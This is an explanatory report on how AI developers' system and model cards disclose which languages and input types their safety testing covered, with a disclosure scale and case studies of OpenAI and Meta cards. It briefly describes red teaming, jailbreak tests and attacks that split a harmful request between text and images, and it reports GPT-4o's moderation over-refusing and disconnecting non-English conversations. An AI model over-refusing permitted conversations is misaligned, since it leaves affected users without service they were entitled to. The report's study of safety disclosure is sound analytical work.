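# Disclosure of language and modality coverage in frontier model safety documentation

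## Safety documents and how they state what was tested

A company that releases a large AI model usually publishes a safety document, commonly called a *system card* or *model card*, at the same time or soon after. The document describes the tests the developer ran before release, gives some of the results, and lists the protections around the model. For anyone outside the company, these cards are the main source on which languages and kinds of input (text, images, audio or video) the developer covered when checking that the model behaves acceptably. This coverage matters because people all over the world use the same few models, by voice and camera as well as keyboard, and outside tests have found that a model can be less safe in other languages than in English.

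### System cards, model cards and risk reports

The model card is the older form. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), when people had no good way to learn where a trained model would fail before they used it. They wanted a short, standard document for policymakers, companies and technically minded individuals. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), their template has nine sections, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and quantitative analyses. The quantitative analyses bear most on language coverage. Developers had mostly compared models by one score over a whole test set. Mitchell and colleagues asked them to break the score down by each factor they had identified as relevant, and by combinations of factors. Language is an obvious factor for a chatbot. The paper's two worked examples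 were a smile detector and a toxicity detector.

The template predates modern chatbots. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised evaluation reporting, it has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, which test whether a model behaves acceptably, for instance by declining to help with a crime. OpenAI used a different format for GPT-4, a system card that covered both the model and the protections OpenAI had built around it, published as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and credits the GPT-4 card with helping to establish the genre. In Samadi's reading, these documents have since become something close to a public argument for releasing the model.

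Safety documents vary widely in length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine pages and refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card on many points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has more than 200 pages. Google's card is shorter partly because Google spreads its material over several documents, which Samadi describes as a model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Meta calls its document the Safety & Preparedness Report and promises to include its risk assessments, evaluation results, reasons for deploying a model and the limitations it is still working on.

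A safety document's name is a poor guide to its contents. In general, a model card is a short standard summary and a system card is a longer report that also covers the safeguards. But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses both terms for the same Anthropic document within a few lines.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. Its risk reports come out on a separate schedule and cover all the company's models as of a given date, which was July 15 for the August 2026 report. They explain how the models' capabilities, the misuses the company fears and the protections relate to each other. The system card is the better place to start for one model's test results.

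In all these cases, the developer writes the document and chooses and runs most of the tests. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, with outside testers contributing in particular areas.

### Four kinds of language coverage

A developer can mean four different things when it writes that a model "covers" a language:

- **Advertised languages** are the ones the developer tells customers its product supports.
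- **Benchmark languages** are the ones in which the developer measured what the model knows or can do, often with translated exam questions.
- **Safety-test languages** are the ones in which testers checked how the model handles harmful requests, and whether it wrongly declines acceptable ones (over-refusal).
- **Safety-training languages** are the languages of the examples from which the model learned to behave this way.

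In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports knowledge scores for many more languages than its main set of harmful requests covers. The introduction describes Claude as multilingual, typically answering in the user's own language, with quality that varies by language, but does not list the languages. Anthropic later reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. The main set of harmful requests is in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Hindi is the only one of MILU's ten Indian languages in that set, which leaves out Tamil and Bengali, among others.

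Readers can most easily mistake capability scores for safety results when the scores are detailed. In October 2025 OpenAI released two safeguard classifiers, models meant to screen content and flag what breaks a policy. Its report, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gives exam scores for each of 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but its safety tables are divided by type of harm and name no language. OpenAI warns twice that the multilingual scores come from a chat setting and do not directly assess how well the models classify content. The Swahili exam score therefore does not show a website owner whether the classifier would recognise a threat written in Swahili.

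Safety training is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, states that safety training rarely occurs in languages other than English, and that when it does, it covers a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. The Forum gives no figures for individual developers, so this is best taken as an insider's general impression. Safety training and testing may also cover different languages, with either including some that the other omits. A model that learned to refuse from English examples may also refuse in French, but only a test in French would show whether it does.

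### Input channels and output channels

The same four distinctions apply to channels, the forms in which a model receives or produces information. A developer may advertise audio input, benchmark the model's understanding of recordings, and still publish safety results only for typed text.

Channels also differ by whether they are inputs or outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video, but produces only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model that accepts the same four kinds of input and produces video with sound. The word "multimodal" fits both models, but their risks differ. The input risk is that someone slips a harmful request past the model in a picture or recording, and the output risk is that the model produces something harmful, such as an abusive image.

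One test rarely covers both image input and image generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of image input in a short section on vision. The disallowed requests in these tests combine text with an image, and graders judge whether the model's response is safe. OpenAI has a separate system card for image generation, the ChatGPT Images 2.6 system card, which appears on its *Deployment safety* page. Input types can differ even within one family of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page describes text and image input for the Gemma 4 family, but audio for only three of the sizes.

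Tests in typed Hindi and spoken English do not show how a model behaves in spoken Hindi. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that multilingual evaluations include images and audio. It also describes attackers who split a request between modalities, putting the reasoning in text and the trigger in a picture.

### The model alone and the product around it

A safety result can describe a chatbot's underlying model alone, the model with its system prompt, or the whole product. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer normally gives the model before a conversation starts. The product may also include safeguard classifiers that screen the user's questions, the model's answers or both.

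Anthropic's harmless response rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that did not assist the harm, depended on the configuration tested. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to the model, with no system prompt. It scored 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final system prompt. That is a difference between about 53 failures per thousand responses and about 5. The model's ranking also changed. It had the lowest rate of the five Claude models compared on the API, but came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best on claude.ai. Neither figure describes the full product, because Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes.

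OpenAI likewise ran its main benchmark of harmful requests on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. It notes that its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, measure only one layer of protection, and that classifiers add another. However, it ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judges the remaining risk acceptable for the model as deployed in Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

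Language coverage can differ between these layers. A classifier trained mostly on English text might miss a request in Telugu that the model would refuse, or the model might answer a request that a better-trained classifier would have blocked. The Frontier Model Forum writes that it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers or both, and it advises developers to test the two separately to find out which one to repair. A business that builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so the claude.ai figure does not describe its product.

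### A scale for how precisely a document states coverage

Developers' descriptions of coverage range from a vague phrase to a full table. The scale below sorts them into five disclosure levels. It is original to this report, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

| Level | Languages | Channels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No statement | No statement | Safety tables for gpt-oss-safeguard, on languages (OpenAI) |
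| 1 | A general mention | A general mention, such as "multimodal" | Safety test "across multiple languages" for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| 2 | A count without names | A count without names | A phrase such as "ten languages", with no list |
| 3 | Named languages, pooled result | Named channels, pooled result | Seven named languages, one overall rate, for Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| 4 | A result for each named language | A result for each named channel | Separate text and image results for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) |

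The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most to speakers of less common languages. OpenAI's exam scores for gpt-oss-safeguard illustrate why, although they measure knowledge rather than safety. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9% over the 14 languages, but it scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. Any pooled safety result can hide a similar gap. Suppose a developer used equal numbers of prompts in seven languages and reported an overall rate of 94.67%. All seven languages could be near that rate, or six could be at 97% and the seventh below 81%.

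Level 4 is close to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. The Frontier Model Forum now goes further and asks for results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, along with how much the human raters disagreed.

The scale measures only how precisely a developer states what it tested. A developer that tested two languages and gave a result for each reaches level 4, while one that tested forty and published only an average stays at level 3, though the second may well have done more work. A level therefore means little without the list of languages tested. Each evaluation gets its own level, because one card can contain several evaluations reported with different precision. Where a developer reports modalities differently, each modality also needs its own level. Google DeepMind's safety table for Gemini 3.1 Pro has separate rows for text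 and images, which is level 4, and no row for audio or video, which is level 0. The level 4 rows give only the change from the previous model (a drop of 0.33% for images) and omit the rate itself.

### Two rules for reading the documents

A developer may have run tests that its safety documents don't mention. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that none had yet appeared. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that the company had tested the model before release. The card that followed had six pages, and Fortune quoted a governance expert who called its safety information "meager".

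A document may also omit what was tested for more ordinary reasons. The method behind a result may be in another document, as with the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card many times. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and by the end of that month had corrected health scores, rewritten part of the alignment section, and added appendices on other models and a new product. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers increasingly keep their tests on weapons and advanced hacking private. Level 0 therefore describes only the document. It does mean that a customer has no published result to rely on, but a reader can safely conclude this only after reading the whole card, including the appendices.

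A statement about one evaluation also does not extend to the rest of the card. Anthropic's seven languages apply to its single-turn tests, in which the model answers one harmful or benign prompt. Readers cannot infer from them which languages Anthropic used in its multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user tries to influence the model over a whole conversation, or in its tests on hacking and biology. "Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for safety in seven languages" is therefore true of the single-turn tests but overstated for the card as a whole. Google's phrase "multiple languages" likewise describes only one automated check against content policies, not the company's separate evaluations of severe risks.

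## 2023 and 2024: from English-centred testing to the first voice model card

In March 2023, people typed to GPT-4. By August 2024, OpenAI was trying out a successor that listened and answered aloud. OpenAI published a system card for each model, and the cards show how its safety testing changed. When OpenAI added a modality, it mostly adapted its existing text tests. The voice model's card has several figures about languages, but OpenAI's clearest statement about the language of its safety work is in the GPT-4 card.

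### GPT-4: safety work "primarily in English"

Most of what outsiders know about the languages used in GPT-4's safety testing comes from a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023. OpenAI wrote that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures and evaluation methods mostly in English and from a US-centred point of view. Most of the alignment data, the examples that taught GPT-4 how to behave, was also in English. OpenAI saw some evidence that the safety measures carried over to other languages but had not tested this robustly.

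The footnote covers safety training, safety tests and classifiers at once, which is rare. It gives an example of a false alarm, in which a safeguard might label a text as hateful when it is not hateful in its own cultural or linguistic setting. A classifier that handles a language badly can also miss hateful text, but OpenAI gave no example of this.

OpenAI's use of a copy of GPT-4 as a grader during training shows how English gets built into a safety measure. The grader read the model's answer and a written rubric, then sorted the answer into a category such as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, or harmful content. Training then rewarded the right category. In the example rubric that OpenAI published, the ideal refusal is an apology that starts with "I" and doesn't use the word "we". That rule is easy to apply in English, but a grader reading a refusal in Korean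 or Hindi would have had to guess at the equivalent.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's knowledge in far more languages. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company used a machine translation service to translate MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English. The languages included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which OpenAI described as low-resource, meaning little digital text exists in them.

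GPT-4 had become much more capable in languages such as Swahili, but OpenAI still checked its behaviour mostly in English. This matters for safety because a model that can answer exam questions in Swahili can probably also give a usable answer to a harmful question, where a weaker model might have produced nonsense.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy 29% more often. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not break these figures down by language. Given the footnote, they are best read as results for English, with an unknown amount of other material mixed in.

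OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It eventually worked with more than 50, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI noted that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK, and thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values.

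The experts did some work in other languages. Preliminary results suggested that GPT-4 could write text favouring autocratic governments in multiple languages when asked. OpenAI did not name the languages, and said more testing was needed to find out whether, and how much, the choice of language changed the model's output.

The card is at level 1 of the disclosure scale for languages, because OpenAI named English but used the word "primarily", which left open whether it tested others. The low level is a little unfair, because the scale measures precision and not candour. A phrase like "tested across multiple languages" would also be at level 1, even though it would have hidden the weakness OpenAI chose to state.

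GPT-4 could accept images from the start, but OpenAI explicitly excluded image capabilities from the card. The scale has no level for a stated exclusion. In practice, the result is the same as level 0 because customers had no image results to rely on, although readers knew not to look for them. In the card's conclusion, OpenAI encouraged other developers to test their safety measures on datasets in multiple languages.

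### GPT-4V: a card for images

OpenAI published the missing image results six months later in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated September 25, which covers the version of GPT-4 that could analyse pictures. Some people had been using it since March. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and low-vision people, had started with a group of nearly 200 testers. By September it had 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 photo descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers had tried the model over three months, and OpenAI sampled their traffic to refine its evaluations.

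The card has separate safety results for image input. After additional training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal test. It refused 100% of requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions about a person that the picture cannot support, such as their job. It also refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos.

Some of these tests were new. For others, covering harms such as encouragement of self-harm and violent or erotic material, OpenAI incorporated images into the text tests it had used for GPT-4. This was a sensible way to check whether images could bypass protections that worked for text. But a test adapted this way keeps the language of the original, and OpenAI had described its original tests as primarily English.

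OpenAI did break down some results by demographic group. Earlier research had found bias in face recognition systems, so OpenAI tested how well the model recognised gender, race and age in photos of different kinds of people, and published the range of scores. But the card doesn't name the language used in any of its safety tests, and none of the six areas that its account of red teaming concentrates on is about languages.

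The red teamers found a cultural gap. When shown a Templar cross, the model gave the symbol's historical meaning but missed that US hate groups have adopted it. The testers noticed this because they knew the American context. Finding similar failures in Indonesia or Nigeria would require testers who know the symbols used there.

To check writing inside uploaded images, OpenAI extracted the text with a text-recognition program and then scored it with its moderation system. Both programs had to handle the user's language and script for the safeguard to work, but OpenAI published no results by language for either.

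The card mentions languages only in its plans for the future, where OpenAI wrote that improving performance in the languages of its global users was becoming increasingly critical, as was improving image recognition relevant to a worldwide audience, and that it would keep investing in both. The card is therefore at level 0 for the languages of its safety tests. It is at level 4 for image input because it reports separate results for images.

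### What researchers found in late 2023

Academic studies from late 2023 compared how leading chatbots, including GPT-4, handled harmful requests in different languages. They generally found that the models gave harmful answers more often outside English, and most often in low-resource languages. This was consistent with OpenAI's footnote from March. Safety training in English carried over only partly to other languages, and least to those in which the model had seen little text.

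It is hard to show that this research changed what OpenAI published. None of the 60 references in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) is a study of safety outside English. OpenAI did recruit many more testers who spoke other languages, and it listed "multilingual observations" among the subjects they covered. That may have been a response to the research. It may also have been a product decision, since OpenAI was advertising large improvements in other languages and a voice assistant has to speak them.

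Other developers also widened their models' coverage in this period. Google designed its first Gemini models, announced in December 2023, to accept text, images, audio and video, and did the same with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024, accepted text and images. Meta began listing supported languages in the model cards for its Llama models.

### GPT-4o: four phases of red teaming

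GPT-4o was a single neural network that accepted any combination of text, audio, images and video, and could produce text, audio and images. It could answer speech with speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation. OpenAI had already released the model with text output only, so it focused the card on the new spoken conversation.

Speech brought risks that earlier cards did not need to cover. The model might imitate a real person's voice, identify a stranger from a recording, or guess at a speaker's intelligence or religion from their voice. OpenAI also expected some harmful content to be worse when spoken than when written.

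More than 100 outside red teamers tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024, and the channels changed with each phase.

| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multi-turn |
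| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Multi-turn, in real time |

The numbers add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. In the fourth, they used the iPhone app, as a customer would, and tested video for the first time. The model also changed from phase to phase, starting with an early version still in development and ending with the final candidates for release.

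This is an unusually clear account of which channels testers could use, and when, but it breaks down few findings by channel. OpenAI used the red teamers' material to design several of its quantitative tests, and sometimes reused it to check safeguards with other voices and examples. The card has no safety score for video. In a footnote, OpenAI states that it evaluated text and images and found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards.

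### What "45 languages" establishes

OpenAI says the red teamers spoke "a total of 45 different languages" and represented 29 countries. This was a clear change from the GPT-4 group, which had ties to the US, Canada and the UK. The language count is the number in the card that readers are most likely to misunderstand.

The figure counts the languages the testers spoke, which may not be the languages they tested in. A tester who speaks Polish, German and English can add three languages to the total, even if she held every conversation with the model in English. OpenAI did not list the 45 languages or state how many testers spoke each one, how many conversations took place in each, or whether those conversations were typed or spoken. The card does not report safety results for any individual language among the 45.

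If the testers used all 45 languages and divided themselves evenly among them, a group of just over 100 would have had two or three people for each language. They would have had to cover about a dozen kinds of risk, including violent content, fraud, privacy and political misinformation, on versions of the model that kept changing. They could have found serious problems, but could not have produced a reliable failure rate for their language.

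A varied group of speakers is valuable even though red teaming is not really meant to produce failure rates, because a fluent speaker notices things that an automated test does not detect. For example, GPT-4o's testers heard the model speak other languages with a non-native accent, and OpenAI listed this as a limitation that might reflect a bias towards certain accents and languages. The 45 languages are therefore evidence that OpenAI had people who could find problems in many languages. They are level 2 on the disclosure scale, a count without names, and even that is generous, because OpenAI counted the languages its testers spoke rather than the languages they tested.

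### Turning text tests into speech

To get enough spoken prompts for its measured results, OpenAI converted its large sets of written prompts to audio with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech program. It played the audio to GPT-4o and scored the words of the spoken replies as text, with the same kind of automated grader it used for written answers. Only a few tests, such as those on imitating voices, assessed the sound itself.

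The method is cheap and makes for a fair comparison between channels, since the same requests go in both as text and as speech. OpenAI described three limits to it:

- **The speech program may fail.** Some text, such as equations and code, is awkward to read aloud. When GPT-4o gave a bad answer, the fault could lie with the model or with the program that had spoken the prompt.
- **Synthetic speech may not resemble real use.** People speak with different intonation and emotion, in noisy rooms, sometimes while others are talking.
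- **A transcript leaves things out.** The model might produce background noises or sound effects, or slip into an unapproved voice, and none of this would appear in the words.

OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that the model's safety was less robust when audio quality was poor or something interrupted its reply, but gave no figures. Tests converted to clean synthetic speech would tend to miss such failures, so their scores may be somewhat better than real calls would have produced.

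The main comparison covers harmful requests and over-refusal. A higher score is better on both.

| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Response was not unsafe, main table | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Acceptable request not refused, main table | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Response was not unsafe, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Acceptable request not refused, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the main table, about 5 in 100 text responses and 7 in 100 audio responses were unsafe. OpenAI took this as evidence that refusals learned in text transferred well to speech. But in an appendix that seems to give the full version of the same evaluation, audio is slightly safer than text, and both are close to perfect. OpenAI did not explain the difference or state how many prompts it used.

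Text and audio are close in both versions, so the general conclusion still holds. But a reader cannot tell from this card whether GPT-4o was slightly less safe, slightly safer, or equally safe when spoken to.

OpenAI reported several other results for audio alone, without specifying a language for any of them. The released model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version. When it should have answered, such as for a recording of a famous quotation, it did so 83% of the time, up from 70%. In a test that combined requests for unsupported guesses about a speaker with questions about traits such as accent, its accuracy rose from 60% to 84%.

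Most of the tests for severe risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, did not use speech. The exception was persuasion, which OpenAI tested in both text and speech. GPT-4o just reached the company's threshold for medium risk in text, but OpenAI rated the risk in speech as low after a study with more than 3,800 participants in US states. Spoken conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human did. The text and voice studies used different methods, so their ratings are not directly comparable, but OpenAI could not have known the voice rating from the text result alone.

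### English voices and a "Non-English" row

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently depending on how they sounded. It used Voice Engine to produce the test prompts in its product's three official voices and in 27 voices sampled from men and women in a wide range of countries. The model did marginally, but not significantly, worse on general knowledge and common sense with the 27 sampled voices than with the official ones. OpenAI did not find that the model's behaviour varied with the voice on an internal set of safety conversations.

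All 27 samples were in English, so the test compared accents within English. It was worth running, because it gives someone who speaks English to the model in Lagos or Manila some reason to expect the same refusals as someone in Chicago. It does not show how the model responds when the person in Lagos switches to Yoruba.

One table in the card has a row for languages other than English. The table covers the classifier that monitored GPT-4o's audio output and ended the conversation if the model stopped using its approved voice.

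| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Non-English | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier caught, and it caught all of them in both rows. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. About 4 in 100 alarms were false in English and about 5 in 100 in the other languages.

The classifier identified whose voice the model was using, not whether the words were harmful, though the table is easy to mistake for a multilingual safety result. Such a classifier might well perform equally in every language, since it does not need to understand the words. The "Non-English" result also pools an unnamed set of languages, which could be just Spanish and French, or forty languages in very different amounts.

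Near this table, OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation could lead to over-refusal in non-English conversations and that the product disconnected more of them than necessary. The company called this a quality and usability problem that it was working on, but did not report how often it happened or in which languages. The problem mattered to the people affected because a disconnection ended their conversation.

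### Why spoken safety in other languages remained unmeasured

Converting a written test into speech does not change its language, so an English prompt is still in English when spoken. OpenAI did not state the language of the prompts it converted. It described them as existing text evaluations, and its last statement about the language of such tests was the GPT-4 footnote. The tests may have included languages other than English by 2024, but no result in the card shows this.

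There is no strong reason to think that a model's safety in spoken Hindi can be estimated by combining its results for spoken English and typed Hindi. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of harmful prompts in typed English, 93% in spoken English and 85% in typed Hindi. Adding the two drops together would give an estimate of about 83% for spoken Hindi. The measured rate could be lower, because the model might understand spoken Hindi much less well than spoken English and fail to recognise a request that it would refuse in writing. If it misunderstood so badly that its answers were useless to anyone, it could instead look safer than the estimate.

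OpenAI screened GPT-4o conversations by transcribing the audio and running its existing text classifier over the transcript. For that to work in Hindi, the transcription has to be accurate and the classifier has to work on Hindi text. Any transcription error carries through to the classifier. OpenAI tested whether refusals transferred from text to audio, but it published no results by language for this screening process.

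Spoken tests in other languages would not have been simple to run. The text-to-speech program would need to sound natural in each language. Otherwise, the first limitation OpenAI listed, that the program itself may cause a failure, would be more serious. Fluent speakers would have to check the translated prompts and a sample of the answers. People also mix languages when they talk, and few written test sets reflect that.

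Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o did well on 22 written tests of medical knowledge, but said future work would have to establish whether this performance carried over to audio, as refusal behaviour had in its tests. The same caution applies to inferring performance in one language from performance in another.

### Five African languages, tested in writing

GPT-4o's card has one detailed set of results by language. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to test the model in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, which have historically had little text on the internet. The group translated two existing tests, ARC-Easy (simple school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions). It also wrote a new reading comprehension test for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

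| Language | ARC-Easy, GPT-4 | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 94.8% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Amharic | 27.4% | 71.4% | 42.6% | 55.4% |
| Hausa | 28.8% | 75.4% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0% | 70.0% | 42.9% | 59.1% |
| Swahili | 83.5% | 86.5% | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| Yoruba | 31.7% | 65.8% | 41.3% | 51.1% |

GPT-4o performed much better than GPT-4, especially in science. In four of the five languages, GPT-4 answered fewer than a third of the science questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered about two thirds or more correctly. The gap with English remained wide on TruthfulQA, at 30 percentage points for Yoruba.

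The text accompanying the tables misstates the results in two places. OpenAI wrote that accuracy on the Hausa science questions rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o, but those are the figures for Amharic. It also wrote that the gap with English had narrowed consistently since GPT-3.5 Turbo across all the languages on both tests. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for two of them, from 14 to 17 points in Swahili and from 25 to 30 in Yoruba, because the English score rose faster.

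These were written tests of knowledge, reading and truthfulness. TruthfulQA is the closest to a safety test, since a false answer about health can hurt someone, but it does not measure whether the model declines harmful requests. The gains may have made testing for refusals more important, because a model that improves from 29% to 75% on science questions in Hausa is much more useful to Hausa speakers, including any who want to misuse it.

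The African-language results show that OpenAI could produce a table by language. It had found partners fluent in the languages, translated hundreds of questions into each, and published the scores separately, along with the number of questions. A safety version would have taken more work, because refusals are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, but it would still have been feasible for five languages.

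### Disclosure levels in the three cards

The levels below are for safety evaluations only, so they leave out the translated exams and the African language tests.

| Model and evaluation | Languages | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, safety tests in general | 1: "primarily in English" | Text only; images expressly excluded |
| GPT-4V, refusals with image input | 0 | 4: separate results for images |
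| GPT-4o, red teaming | 2: testers spoke 45 unnamed languages | 3: channels named for each phase, few separate findings |
| GPT-4o, harmful requests | 0 | 4: separate results for text and audio |
| GPT-4o, consistency across voices | 4: one language, English | 4: audio only |
| GPT-4o, unapproved voices | 4 for English, 1 for the rest | 4: audio only |

Between 2023 and 2024 OpenAI became much more precise about which channels it had tested. It reported tests of images and then speech, with a score for each. Its disclosure about languages changed much less. The only two safety evaluations at level 4 are about voices, and English is the only language either one names.

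In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI also referred readers to the GPT-4 card for disallowed written content and the development of its text classifiers. A reader who followed that reference in August 2024 to find out which languages those protections had been tested in would have reached the footnote from March 2023.

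## Open-weight model cards that list supported languages, 2023 to 2026

In its Llama model cards, Meta lists the languages each model supports and leaves responsibility for any other language to whoever deploys the model. Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run them on their own hardware.

Responsibility is a bigger question for a downloaded model than for a chatbot hosted by its developer. OpenAI could monitor GPT-4o conversations and end one that went wrong. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says Meta cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users share them. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to install safeguard classifiers. Meta's main remaining protection is the behaviour it trained into the model, which others can weaken with further training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable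 US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the particular risks of open weights as the company's reason for adding safety training.

### From one language to twelve

The Llama 2 card, from July 2023, limited the model's intended use to English, listed all other languages as out of scope, and stated that Meta's testing had been in English. The cards for later releases listed more languages.

| Model | Supported languages | Use in other languages | Image input |
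|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | English | Out of scope | None |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Discouraged without fine-tuning and added controls | None |
| Llama 4 (2025) | The same eight, plus Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese | Out of scope, but developers may fine-tune for them | Tested with up to five images |

In the Llama 3.1 card, Meta explained the limit by warning that the model might produce text in languages where it did not meet Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. A "supported" language was therefore one in which Meta had judged the model's safety and quality good enough.

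NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page reproduces Meta's card for Llama 4. Meta trained this model on 200 languages and supports 12 of them. Developers may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) for the other 188, but they are then responsible for ensuring its safe use in those languages.

### Whether Meta tested the languages it listed

Meta tested Llama 2 in the one language it supported. The tested and supported languages matched nearly as well for Llama 3.1, although the evidence is in Meta's research paper on the Llama 3 models and not in the card. The paper charts how often the largest model broke Meta's safety policies and how often it refused acceptable requests, separately for each of the eight languages, which is level 4 on the disclosure scale. Meta's researchers also reported that safety training in English did not carry over readily to other languages,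 so they gathered safety examples for each one. OpenAI had been more hopeful about this carryover in its GPT-4 footnote a year earlier, but had not tested it robustly.

The Llama 4 card is much vaguer. Meta wrote that it had built benchmarks for the weaknesses of particular capabilities, and gave "multilingual" as one example. Its red team included content specialists who knew the problems of specific regional markets, and Meta extended its child safety tests to cover several languages and several images at once. But the card doesn't name the languages used in any of these tests or give any safety scores. It is at level 1 for languages in safety testing, although its list of supported languages is complete.

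Meta also tested Llama 4 with Llama Guard 3, its 2024 safeguard classifier built for the eight languages of Llama 3.1. The card does not report how well the classifier worked in Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog or Vietnamese, the four languages Meta had added since. Meta recommends deploying the model with such a classifier, so a company launching a Vietnamese chatbot would want this information.

The list of supported languages is still useful because it shows which languages Meta was willing to vouch for, and Meta probably ran some safety tests in them. The Llama 3 paper showed that Meta had run such tests, but for Llama 4 readers have to infer it.

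### The limit on images

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page lists the same 12 languages for Llama 4 but lists image understanding as "English-only". Meta therefore supports using the model for a Hindi text chatbot, but not for answering questions in Hindi about a photo.

The card doesn't include this restriction. It describes the model's input as "multilingual text and image" and gives only the five-image limit, beyond which developers should do additional testing. Someone who read only the card could reasonably conclude that all 12 languages work with images. It is also unclear whether "English-only" refers to the user's question, the writing inside the image, or both, which would matter to a tourist who asks in English about a Thai road sign.

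Few developers state a limit for a combination of language and channel. Meta did, but developers who downloaded the model from another company's site might never open the page that states it.

### Muse Glimmer: the list leaves the card

Meta's newer open models belong to the Muse family. The card on Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, from August 2026, describes a model that can run on a good home computer and takes text and images. Meta states that the model does not support audio, and that it handles video only as a series of frames and was not specifically optimised for this.

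The Muse Glimmer model card has no list of languages. Meta trained the model on data from more than 100 languages and acknowledges that it did not evaluate the model on all of them. It warns that performance may be worse "outside the strongly supported set", but does not define that set. Developers should run their own safety tests in the languages they plan to use. Developers building on Llama 4 had the same duty, but Meta does not tell Muse Glimmer developers which languages its own work covered.

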